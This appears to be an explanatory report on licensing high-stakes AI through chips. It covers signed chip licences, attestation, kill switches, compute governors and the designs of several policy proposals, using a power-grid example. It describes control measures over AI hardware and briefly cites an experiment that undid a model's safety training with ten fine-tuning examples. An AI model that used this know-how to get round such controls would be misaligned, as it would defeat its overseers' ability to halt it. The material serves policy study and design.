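# Licensing High-Stakes AI Through the Hardware It Runs On

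## What does it mean to tie permission to use AI to the hardware it runs on?

Hardware-based licensing of artificial intelligence is proposed regulation that would allow an AI system to run only on computer chips that meet a public authority's conditions. In one version, the chips must have safety features that an authorised body has certified. In another, each chip also needs a chip licence, which is a digitally signed file that a regulator keeps renewing. Without it, the chip stops or slows down. The proposals concern high-stakes AI, meaning AI whose failure or misuse could cause grave harm. This includes systems that run power grids, medical devices or vehicles, as well as the most capable general models. The proposals are part of the wider field of compute governance, which is based on the idea that processing power ("compute") is the ingredient of AI that governments can most easily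 control.

A hypothetical company operates a regional electricity grid. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so the company's control room forecasts demand and tells power stations and batteries to produce more or less. The company wants an AI system to issue those instructions itself. The regulator agrees, on condition that the system runs only on a certified model of chip and that every chip has a licence that lapses after thirty days unless the regulator renews it.

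Real grids already use AI in more limited ways. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning that gives staff real-time recommendations while people still make the decisions. Utilities also use AI to forecast demand and to choose which equipment to maintain first. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that they hold back from wider use partly because they cannot audit the outputs. One expert in the article doubted that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had done, or why. Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that New York's regulators had audited utilities' use of AI and warned of new risks to critical infrastructure. Unlike these utilities, the imagined company lets its AI system act, and its regulator is also concerned with the chip the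 system runs on.

### A rule, a certificate and a lock

The regulator's condition bundles together a legal rule, a certificate and a technical lock, and it is easy to run them into one.

The legal rule sets out who needs permission, and for what. In this example, it might forbid anyone from letting an AI system dispatch electricity without a deployment licence, which is a legal permission from the authority. The rule is enforced through inspectors, fines and courts, but it changes nothing in the machine, so the system would still work if the company broke the law by switching it on without a licence.

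The European Union's AI Act treats AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. The duties that follow will apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement described in Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of draft EU guidelines, a system falls into this category only if it is meant for use as a safety component and meets further conditions, so the imagined balancing system would not automatically qualify.

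A certificate records what somebody tested and against which standard. The grid company could need two certificates, one for the chip and one for the balancing system. A laboratory might certify the chip after trying to extract its secret keys or load altered software onto it. Another body might certify the balancing system after running it through simulated storms and power-station failures. One certificate can't replace the other, because a chip that passes every security test can still run a model that blacks out a city, and any technician might be able to tamper with the chip that runs a thoroughly tested model.

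The technical lock limits what the chip can do. Once the thirty days are up, the chip stops or slows, whatever the company's legal position. Similar locks already exist without any AI law requiring them. iPhones prevent users from installing unauthorised applications, and some chipmakers sell "operating licenses" that let them deactivate certain chip features remotely. Both examples come from *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The paper's general term for such features is hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are secure components built into AI chips or related hardware that help to restrict use or verify compliance.

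A regime may have one, two or all three of these, and even when it has all three, they can give conflicting results. Suppose the grid company installs a new version of its model without asking. It has broken the rule, and the certificate for the old version no longer describes what is running. But the lock may stay open, because neither the chip nor its licence has changed. Or suppose a clerk at the regulator forgets to send out the licence renewals. The chips stop even though the company has its permission and its certificates, and for a grid that could do more damage than the unapproved update.

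The word "licence" adds to the confusion because it means both the legal permission and the file on the chip. A court can suspend the permission while the chips keep running, and an engineer with the right secret key can stop the chips without going to court.

### The chip and its keys

A developer trains an AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Running the finished model on new input, called inference, takes far less processing each time. The grid company would probably do little training itself. It would buy or adapt a model and then run it day and night. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the supercomputers that train the largest models contain tens of thousands of specialised chips, while a single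 copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen.

Those specialised chips are data-centre AI chips, expensive processors such as Nvidia's H100 that are installed in racks by the thousand and connected by fast links. An embedded chip is a small processor inside other equipment, such as a pump, a phone or a substation controller. A balancing system built on a large language model would need data-centre chips, but a compact forecasting model might run on one industrial computer in the control room. Most of the policy literature is written with only data-centre chips in mind.

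When the grid company powers up its machine, each chip first runs firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. Anyone who can replace the firmware can usually remove the limits it imposes, so the chip needs to distinguish the maker's firmware from an altered copy. It does this by checking the firmware's digital signature.

A signature scheme uses a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The signer keeps one secret (the signing key) and publishes the other. The signer uses the secret number to compute a signature for a file, and anybody with the public number can check that the signature fits that file. If a single character of the file changes, the check fails, and without the secret number nobody can feasibly compute a signature that passes. To license a chip, the regulator signs a file that names that chip and an expiry date, and the chip checks the signature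 before it runs at full speed. Editing the date makes the check fail, and the file will not work on another chip because it names the original one.

All this fails if an attacker can replace the public number inside the chip with their own or read the chip's secrets. The part of the chip that holds those keys is called the root of trust. It is fixed at manufacture, and every other security check depends on it. Nvidia fuses the keys into its H100 chip, which then verifies the signature on its firmware at start-up, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of twenty proposed mechanisms. So the basic parts are already on sale, though Nvidia built them to protect cloud customers from one another, not to make a chip's owner comply with a regulator's terms.

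A chip with its own secret key can also sign statements about itself, which is called attestation. The regulator's computer sends a request, the chip returns a signed description of its hardware, firmware or software, and the regulator checks the signature against the chipmaker's records. Attestation gives information to a remote party but does not itself stop the chip from doing anything, so that party has to decide how to respond.

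The information may also be less than the grid regulator wants. A signed record of how the machine started up does not identify the model running on it unless engineers arrange to include the model file itself in the measurement, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that not all deployments do this today. A chip can attest that a particular model used a particular amount of compute, but, as *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out, it cannot attest that the result was harmless.

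### Why governance proposals turn to chips

A government that wants to control AI could try to attach its conditions to chips, training data, algorithms, finished models or engineers. Sastry and colleagues give the standard argument for choosing chips, which is that a government can detect large collections of them, deny people access to them and measure their computing power, and that very few firms make them.

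The largest AI clusters are easy to detect because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a building, cooling and a grid connection to match. Access to chips can also be restricted because they are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing power at once. Algorithms and model files are harder to restrict because, once they are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

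Very few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues reported that the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, that the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC depends on, and that Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Those shares date from 2020 to 2023 and may have shifted since. Ownership has become more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

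A rule aimed at high-end data-centre AI chips would also leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. These chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure to argue that regulation could be tightly targeted.

Outsiders can only roughly estimate how many AI chips exist and who has them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, measures compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would supply the same processing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* divides the total among owners using company filings, capital spending, analysts' estimates and a study of the largest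 data centres. Estimates for a single developer can vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) places Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. These estimates are good enough to show which companies have the most compute, but they don't help anyone find a particular chip or learn what it is doing.

Smugglers can also get around efforts to withhold chips. CNAS describes one who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

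The argument above applies fully to the grid company if its balancing system runs on rented chips in a big cloud company's data centre. Very little of it applies if the system runs on a handful of embedded chips in the control room, because those chips draw a trivial amount of power and are much less rare. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of compute governance.

The regulator already knows a grid operator's name and the address of its control room, and can send an inspector, so making the company easier to find is a weak reason to put a lock on its chips. A better reason is that a lock takes effect without waiting for an inspector, even when the company wants to keep using the AI.

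### Sale, training and deployment

A government can impose a hardware condition when a chip changes hands, when a developer trains a model on it, or when someone deploys the finished system.

Conditions on export and sale are the most developed. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Such controls take effect before the chips are delivered. Afterwards, as CNAS observes, neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds the chips, and much of the interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms comes from wanting to close that gap. An export control can prevent the grid company from getting the chips, but it doesn't govern whether they may run a power network.

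Conditions on training usually depend on how much computation it takes, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. These duties fall on the developer, who may be in another country and may have finished training years before the grid company buys the model. A specialised balancing model could also cause a blackout even if its training took far less computation than either threshold.

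A condition on deployment would apply to the grid company itself, when the system starts to control something that matters. Licensing high-stakes AI through its hardware concerns this point of control, which is the least explored of the three. Most hardware proposals concern sale or training instead. CNAS write mainly about export controls. O'Gara and colleagues want the mechanisms aimed at the handful of firms that develop the most capable models. Ansari finds that most of the twenty mechanisms in the hardware survey are suited to monitoring and controlling training.

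Sastry and colleagues expect rules on deployment but argue that such rules could not prevent the worst harms by themselves. Running a copy of a model takes relatively little compute, so regulators will struggle to find every copy, particularly after a theft or a public release. Some harms also spread well beyond the place where the model runs, as when a model designs a pathogen and the design circulates. Both points are strong reasons to doubt that deployment rules would stop a criminal group with stolen weights, but they apply much less to an electricity company that has a known site and could lose its licence.

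The case for focusing on training also looks weaker than it did, because more of what AI can do now depends on how people run it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a companion to the hardware survey, lists three causes: developers get better answers by spending more compute on each question, build modest models into agents with tools and memory, and compress capable models until they fit on consumer hardware. Yet the EU and US thresholds, and the UK's emerging code of practice, attach no obligation to running a model, however much compute that takes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was already split about evenly between serving users and research and development.

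Some of the technology for a hardware-based condition on deployment is nearly ready. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari estimates that attested inference, in which protected hardware certifies which model produced an answer, is two to three years from being ready, and judges that the obstacle is vendors' product choices rather than missing technology. Licensing that the chip itself enforces is further off, and Ansari classes it in the hardware survey as still needing research and development.

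## Who has proposed it, and what would each proposal require?

Nobody seems to have published the exact regime imagined for the grid company, where one regulator licenses both an AI system and the chips it runs on. Most proposals come from people worried about smuggled chips or about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and they require permission for a chip or a large cluster of chips. A few require permission for a particular use, such as hospital triage, and mostly don't regulate the hardware. The proposals also differ over who gives permission, what the chip has to do, and what happens when permission is refused.

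### Export relief for chips that carry a lock

Later plans draw on CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. By then, smugglers were evading US export controls and the controls were costing American chipmakers sales, so the three proposed moving some of the enforcement into the chip. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would have a hardened security module that checks for valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, if one is required, an operating licence. If any check failed, the module would stop the chip from operating.

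The chip's maker or a regulator would issue the licence and renew it periodically, much as a software firm renews a product key. CNAS suggests withholding it from an owner who got the chip in breach of an export agreement, or from a user who refuses a legally required check on what the chip is doing. Neither ground concerns how well the AI works, so if the grid company had bought its chips lawfully and cooperated with the checks, it would keep its licence even if its balancing model were dangerously bad.

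Chipmakers would need a reason to build the module. CNAS suggested "advance export market commitments", an idea borrowed from vaccine policy, where governments promise a market for a vaccine before anyone has developed it. The US Commerce Department would promise chip firms access to foreign customers if they built in specified security features. It could promise not to extend export controls to new countries, or relax its usual refusal of exports to China for lower-risk buyers. This would cost the Treasury nothing, because the firms' reward would be revenue they would otherwise lose to the controls. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* revived the idea in 2025, proposing looser export rules for chips whose built-in features make misuse harder.

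CNAS proposed starting with firmware updates on exported chips, then making the hardware tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a permanent trace, and only later making it resist interference. It estimated that leading firms could do the main engineering in 18 months to four years. Tamper-evident hardware could be enough where inspectors can check it from time to time, so it suits a power company with a known address far better than a data centre in a hostile country.

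### Tiers for models and a governor for clusters

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes using similar hardware for a much larger purpose. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He wants governments to prevent superintelligence and tightly control artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent.

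His plan has two parts. The first is a set of legal licences for models, which he sorts into five risk tiers in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human. A "safety case" in the table is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Which systems | Condition for training | Condition for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | None | None |
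| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | None | Depends on risk and use; national authorities may have to approve a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent audits, with approval wherever people can use the model |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
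| RT-4 | Anything above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in training or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Aguirre counts self-driving cars as strong in autonomy, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as strong in intelligence because it matches human experts at its own narrow task. The grid company's balancing system is also strong in autonomy because it acts without a person approving each step. If it also matches expert controllers, it is strong in two respects and falls into RT-2, which requires a safety case and outside audits. A less capable version would fall into RT-1 and might face lighter conditions. That is backwards for a power grid, because the less capable controller is more likely to cause a blackout. The tiers track general capability because Aguirre's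 main worry is AI that escapes human control. He accepts that some uses deserve a higher tier whatever the system's general abilities, and gives the example of an expert virology model. A regulator could treat electricity the same way.

The licences are based on safety cases and audits, and do not require the mathematical proofs of safety that Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want hardware to check. They also do not require special chips, unless a developer builds the RT-3 kill switch into one.

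The second part of the plan uses chips to limit computation. In Aguirre's worked example, the US government would give hardware makers about a year to meet new requirements. Any chip in a fast-linked cluster capable of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second would then need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive the cluster's requests for more computation and data on its activity. According to the essay's eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, the governor would by default be the company that sold the chips, though permission could require signatures from several bodies. The governor could grant permission for small amounts of time or computation. If it stopped granting permission, the model would stop soon afterwards.

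An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster threshold works out at

10<sup>18</sup> ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> = 1,000 H100s.

Aguirre gives the same figure and says it equals about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which would cost about $5 million. The B200 figure holds only for 4-bit arithmetic, in which each chip performs around 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. In 16-bit arithmetic, each performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so the threshold rises to roughly 450 chips. Companies often run finished models at low precision to save money, so 100 is a reasonable figure for deployment. But a legal threshold in FLOP per second is ambiguous by a factor of four or more unless the precision is specified. Aguirre does ask for a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to set the counting rules.

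The grid company is unlikely to need even 100 chips. It would never deal with a governor if it ran its AI on its own small machine. If it rented space in a large cloud cluster, it would depend on one indirectly, and a refusal prompted by another customer's behaviour could also stop the grid's AI.

The RT-4 speed cap is about 100,000 H100s, a hundred times the cluster threshold. A cluster that size would need about 116 days at full speed to reach the training cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The speed cap covers the computation behind an AI's outputs, which Aguirre defines as every calculation that could have changed them. So thousands of copies serving separate customers would seem to count individually, while AI agents passing work to each other might count as a single system.

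Aguirre accepts that his limits on computation will become outdated. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same held for the most capable models, a system that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train now would take 10<sup>26</sup> in two and a half years, and the cap would have to fall too. Faster chips create the opposite problem, because the cluster threshold would cover smaller and smaller groups of them and eventually single processors.

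The two parts of the plan are also only loosely connected. National authorities judge the safety case, and the governor rations computation. The worked example does not require the governor to cut off a model whose safety case has failed, so a rejected system would still run on a small cluster, although illegally.

### Chips that stop when permission stops

Nine days after Aguirre's essay, his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, sent the White House a narrower proposal. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), written by the institute's government affairs chief Jason Van Beek, calls for an executive order requiring "continuous affirmative licensing" of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, would operate the scheme for clusters above a computational threshold that the submission doesn't specify. Authorised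 servers would keep sending renewal signals. A chip would disable itself if a check failed or if it detected that it was outside its approved area (geofencing). Tamper-resistant modules would guard against attempts to bypass the controls.

The submission compares this to a dead-man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go, because nobody has to decide to refuse. A fault in the licensing server would have the same effect as a refusal unless the designers added a grace period, so the grid company could lose its balancing system during a storm. The institute also wants every advanced AI system to have an off-switch that halts it automatically if it behaves dangerously and requires a human to restart it. That makes sense for a system whose worst failure is running out of control, but a power grid still needs balancing after its AI stops, so the operator would need people or simpler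 software ready to take over at once.

The chips in question are those that run "RESTRICT" models, the institute's name for AI too dangerous to let adversaries have. An expert body such as NIST would define these models by their potential for catastrophic cyberattacks or biological weapons and by the intelligence agencies' assessments, with no exception for open-source releases. But the licence applies to clusters above a certain size, whatever they run. Depending on where officials set the threshold, a thief could run a stolen RESTRICT model on a few dozen chips without ever renewing a licence, while a large cluster doing weather forecasts might have to keep renewing one. Bills in Congress have since taken up the location checks, which avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the chip is running.

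A separate recommendation would give AI companies "privileged" access to the energy grid only if they took verifiable security measures against foreign theft. The Bureau of Industry and Security would set the measures and the Department of Energy would enforce them. The submission warns that attackers who compromised AI systems on the grid could manipulate its operations, but the condition applies to AI developers as electricity customers. It would not require a utility to get permission before putting an untested AI system in charge of dispatch.

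Other campaigners would use chip licences to prevent dangerous models from being created. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide regime that would cap the operations chips may perform, require licences that the chips check offline, keep a global chip register and limit chip production. Hardware could automatically shut down a cluster that exceeded the cap. One of the group works at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. They argue that present policy concentrates on how people use AI and neglects the machines that train it, so their scheme has little to offer a regulator worried about a modest model in a single control room.

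The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most elaborate plan in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that chipmakers would sell only to licensed customers, and both countries would move their AI chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single world regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

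The plan's unusual feature is its refusal mechanism, cryptographic software that would eventually let either government halt the chips' work at any time. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, describes the mechanism. Until the software was ready, the plan would rely on cruder kill switches. If the deal collapsed, each side could use kill switches to destroy the chips the other had acquired under it. Read literally, the plan would let Beijing switch off an AI system balancing an American power grid, or Washington a Chinese one. Negotiators could exempt critical services, but each exemption would leave some chips outside the other side's reach, and the deal depends on there being very few such chips.

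### Subsidies for chips that report on themselves

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes paying people to use governed chips, whereas the other plans all work by withholding something. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer AI processors, so for much of the world a downloaded model is the main route to capable AI. If governments close that route without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and unsupervised copies.

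Restriction would also leave a weakness in closed models. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The attack worked on an open model and also on a closed OpenAI model, because OpenAI let customers retrain it.

Gomes would have development banks or special funds subsidise governed chips for national health systems, farming advice services and educational platforms. The chips would produce a signed record of any training run above a set size, and would tie the most capable models to approved machines so that nobody could secretly run extra copies. They would also regularly report that they were still complying with these requirements. Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would check the reports, so that poorer countries would not have to submit to inspectors from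 richer ones.

A chip that missed its check-in would lose some capability but would not shut down at once. Persistent offenders would face closer monitoring, then suspended certification, and in serious cases export controls and the loss of shared computing resources. For a hospital, this is much safer than a dead-man's switch, depending on which capability the chip loses. Slower scan reading would be a nuisance, but falling back on a less accurate model could harm patients.

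Gomes picked health, farming and education because the benefits there would be easy to see and political resistance would be low. The choice has little to do with how much harm a failure could do, and the three rules don't require evidence that a diagnostic system works. Gomes says they leave people free to build, train and deploy what they like. The first two rules would barely affect a clinic that uses a small downloaded model, so only the check-in would matter.

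The subsidies also have to compete with hardware that is already widespread. Gomes's case for open models relies on small versions that run on ordinary servers and consumer machines, none of which would have to report to anyone. A subsidy might persuade a health ministry to buy governed chips, but it offers no incentive to a user who wants to avoid oversight. Gomes accepts that old chips will stay outside the system for years and compares this to the long transition governments tolerated when phasing out leaded petrol. The comparison is weaker for the rule on approved machines, because once a developer has published a model's weights, they will run on any sufficiently powerful chip that doesn't check them, including chips sold before the rule began.

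### Few plans name a critical sector

Very few proposals from 2025 and 2026 appear to require AI in a named critical sector to run on certified chips. Several others come close but meet only part of that description.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes approving AI systems for particular uses. Daniel Djan Saparning, an AI engineer, points out that regulators give aircraft airworthiness certificates, but no equivalent document states that a particular AI system may do a particular job in a particular hospital. His scheme would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and ease of audit. Every score has to reach the threshold for that country and sector, so a high score for control cannot make up for a low one for audit. In safety-critical work, a score has to reach the threshold even after the margin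 of error is subtracted. If the threshold for control were 70, a system that scored 74 give or take 6 would fail, because its true score might be 68. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but requires a high score for approval, so the formula needs to be changed so that a high score means low risk.

A system that passed would receive a signed certificate stating its permitted use, any conditions and an expiry date. Hospitals, ports and insurers could look up the certificate, and the authority could suspend or revoke it after an accident. The scheme relies on signatures and public logs and needs no special chip, so refusing a certificate would have only legal force.

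China has gone furthest in certifying chips for critical sectors. DIGITIMES (2026) reported that on 26 May 2026 two state evaluation centres named nine AI chips that had passed the first level of security and reliability tests. Yicai Global's *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* describes the certification as a passport into critical sectors for domestic products. An anonymous source in Tom's Hardware's *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement* said that chipmakers can choose whether to submit a chip, so a chip missing from the list has not necessarily failed the tests. The certificate helps a buyer choose a chip but does not lock the chip after purchase. It also serves industrial policy, as all nine chips are Chinese designs and the wider programme grew out of efforts to replace American processors.

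A Western version might begin with government purchasing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which describes FlexHEG, a second processor that would enforce rules on an AI chip, suggests requiring tamper protection and attestation in chips for high-security government work. It also suggests adding them to security standards for data centres. But it notes that many of the parts, including tamper protection suited to AI chips, don't yet have a standard that a buyer could cite.

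Cloud companies already license individual deployments in software. Ansari describes how providers tie access to a named organisation, project or access key, and how Google's cloud service requires customers to complete an extra consent step before using the most advanced models. A provider can revoke access at any time. If the grid company rented its model this way, its regulator could order the provider to end its access, and a lock in the chip would add little. The lock would matter more if the company ran its own copy of the model on its own machines.

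*Resourced Authority* is the nearest design for that situation, since it concerns AI agents already at work. A governing body signs a licence that specifies the model, a time window and a computation budget. The device counts each use against the budget and stops at the limit, without having to contact anyone. To refuse permission, the governing body issues no new licence. Whoever holds the signing key is in effect the authority, and that could be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholders who have to agree.

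This licence specifies both a model and a limit, so a sector regulator could combine it with a certificate like Saparning's and sign a file only for a system that had passed its tests for a stated job. The budget would need careful planning on a power grid, where a long cold spell could use up a month's allowance early. The table compares this design with the other plans.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Who grants it | What the hardware must do | What happens on refusal |
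|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Operating a data-centre AI chip, where a licence applies | The chipmaker or a regulator | Check firmware, software and licence in a security module | The module blocks the chip |
| Aguirre | Models, by risk tier; clusters above 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second | National authorities for models; a governor, by default the chip seller, for clusters | Report activity and request more computation | Training or deployment is illegal; the cluster stops when its allowance runs out |
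| Future of Life Institute | Clusters above an unstated threshold that run RESTRICT models | The Bureau of Industry and Security | Receive renewal signals, check location, resist tampering | The chips disable themselves |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a compute threshold | Authorities under a global regime | Cap operations and check a licence | The hardware blocks the run or shuts down the cluster |
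| AI Futures Project | Buying, reselling and housing AI chips | Each country's government, with the other country auditing | Allow the US or China to halt it | The buyer gets no chips; either country can halt those in use |
| Gomes | Nothing; subsidised chips report on themselves | Regional authorities check the reports | Sign training records, tie top models to approved machines, check in | Reduced capability, then suspended certification |
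| *Resourced Authority* | Running an AI agent for a set time and budget | Whoever holds the signing key | Count each use and stop at the limit | The agent stops when its licence or budget runs out |
| Saparning | One AI system in one use and one country | The certifying authority, under that country's thresholds | Nothing special | Operating the system is illegal |

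## How would a chip check a licence before it runs?

Most of these plans depend on a chip that stops working when its permission runs out. The usual proposal is a chip that is off by default and stays on only while it has a recent licence. This is called offline licensing because the chip can run without a connection between one licence and the next. An authority can't rely on sending the chip an "off" signal instead, because a smuggler can disconnect it from the internet and shield it from outside signals.

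### From request to shutdown

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the exchange in detail. Each step blocks a different way of cheating.

1. The chip generates a random number, called a nonce, and its owner sends the number to the authority. An old licence contains an old number, so the owner can't use the same licence twice.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that contains this number and a usage allowance. The signature prevents the owner from forging a licence or raising its allowance.
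3. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and checks that the licence contains the number it has just generated. A licence copied from another chip fails because it contains that chip's number.
4. The chip adds the allowance to a counter, then subtracts from the counter as it works, so one approval can't last indefinitely.
5. At zero, the chip stops or slows down until a new licence arrives. The owner can't get around a refusal by ignoring it.

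The first step fails if the same random number ever comes up twice. Petrie's numbers are 128 binary digits long, which gives about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possibilities. He estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one is about 10<sup>-25</sup>. (His stated assumptions actually multiply out to 3.6 trillion licences, which makes a match ten times less likely again.)

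The counter returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. In an ordinary data centre, this causes a short delay after each restart. It could be much worse for the grid company, because if a blackout outlasts the control room's backup batteries, the chips restart with no allowance and need a reply from the authority when phone and internet links may also be down. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give operators time to repair a broken link, and backup plans such as satellite links or even carrying licences by hand on storage devices. Long licences don't help after a restart, though, because the restart erases any remaining allowance.

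*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that allows spare licences. It uses serial numbers instead of random ones. Each licence names one chip and has its own number, and the chip accepts only a number higher than the last one it used. The authority can issue licences without first receiving anything from the chip, so it could give the grid company three extra licences to keep for emergencies.

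Spares also weaken the authority's control. Three spare thirty-day licences would let the company keep running for ninety days after the regulator withdrew its approval. To prevent hoarding, Petrie proposes that the authority demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. For a power grid, a better compromise might be a few spares that last only a day each, which would be long enough to restore communications.

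### Thirty days for 10,000 chips

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, and the authority licenses them for thirty days. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the most the chips can do is

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The licence allows 2.6 times the EU AI Act's training threshold for systemic risk. At full speed, the cluster would pass that threshold in 11.6 days. If the authority learned something alarming after two days, it could refuse the next licence, but the current one would allow another 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Shorter licences reduce this remaining computation but require more renewals.

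| Length of licence | Most that 10,000 chips can do before renewal | Licences the authority issues in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 3.65 million |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | About 521,000 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | About 122,000 |

If licences lasted thirty days, the authority would sign 10,000 at the start, each allowing one chip 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. It would have to sign another 10,000 before the thirtieth day, and would probably send them several days early so that a lost message didn't stop the cluster. Software can do the signing, but deciding whether the company should still have its licences is harder.

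Petrie suggests that applications could state who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If inspectors then found chips missing, the regulator could stop renewing those chips' licences. The grid regulator might also ask whether the balancing model had changed since its tests, although nothing in this design would check the answer. A control room with no internet connection could still apply, because staff can collect the chips' identity numbers and email them from another computer. Al Ramiah and colleagues also allow licences to be delivered on physical media.

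*Resourced Authority* separates the slow loop in which the authority sets allowances and signs licences from the fast loop in which the device counts its use. The hardware also has a ceiling that no licence can exceed, which limits the damage if an official enters too large an allowance by mistake.

If a thirty-day licence sets its allowance in FLOP, it lasts thirty days only when the chip runs at full speed. At half speed, it lasts sixty. A true expiry date needs a clock that the owner can't turn back. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) includes one protected against tampering. Petrie instead counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because they track running time closely and every AI chip can count them. His sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly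 an H100's speed. A thirty-day licence would need about 4.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles.

The users a licence restricts would depend on what it meters. O'Gara and colleagues list energy, memory transfers and traffic between chips among the things a licence could limit. A cap on traffic between chips would restrict a large training run, which spreads its work over thousands of chips, but would hardly affect a small balancing model on one machine, whereas a cap on running time would affect both equally.

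### Where to put the lock

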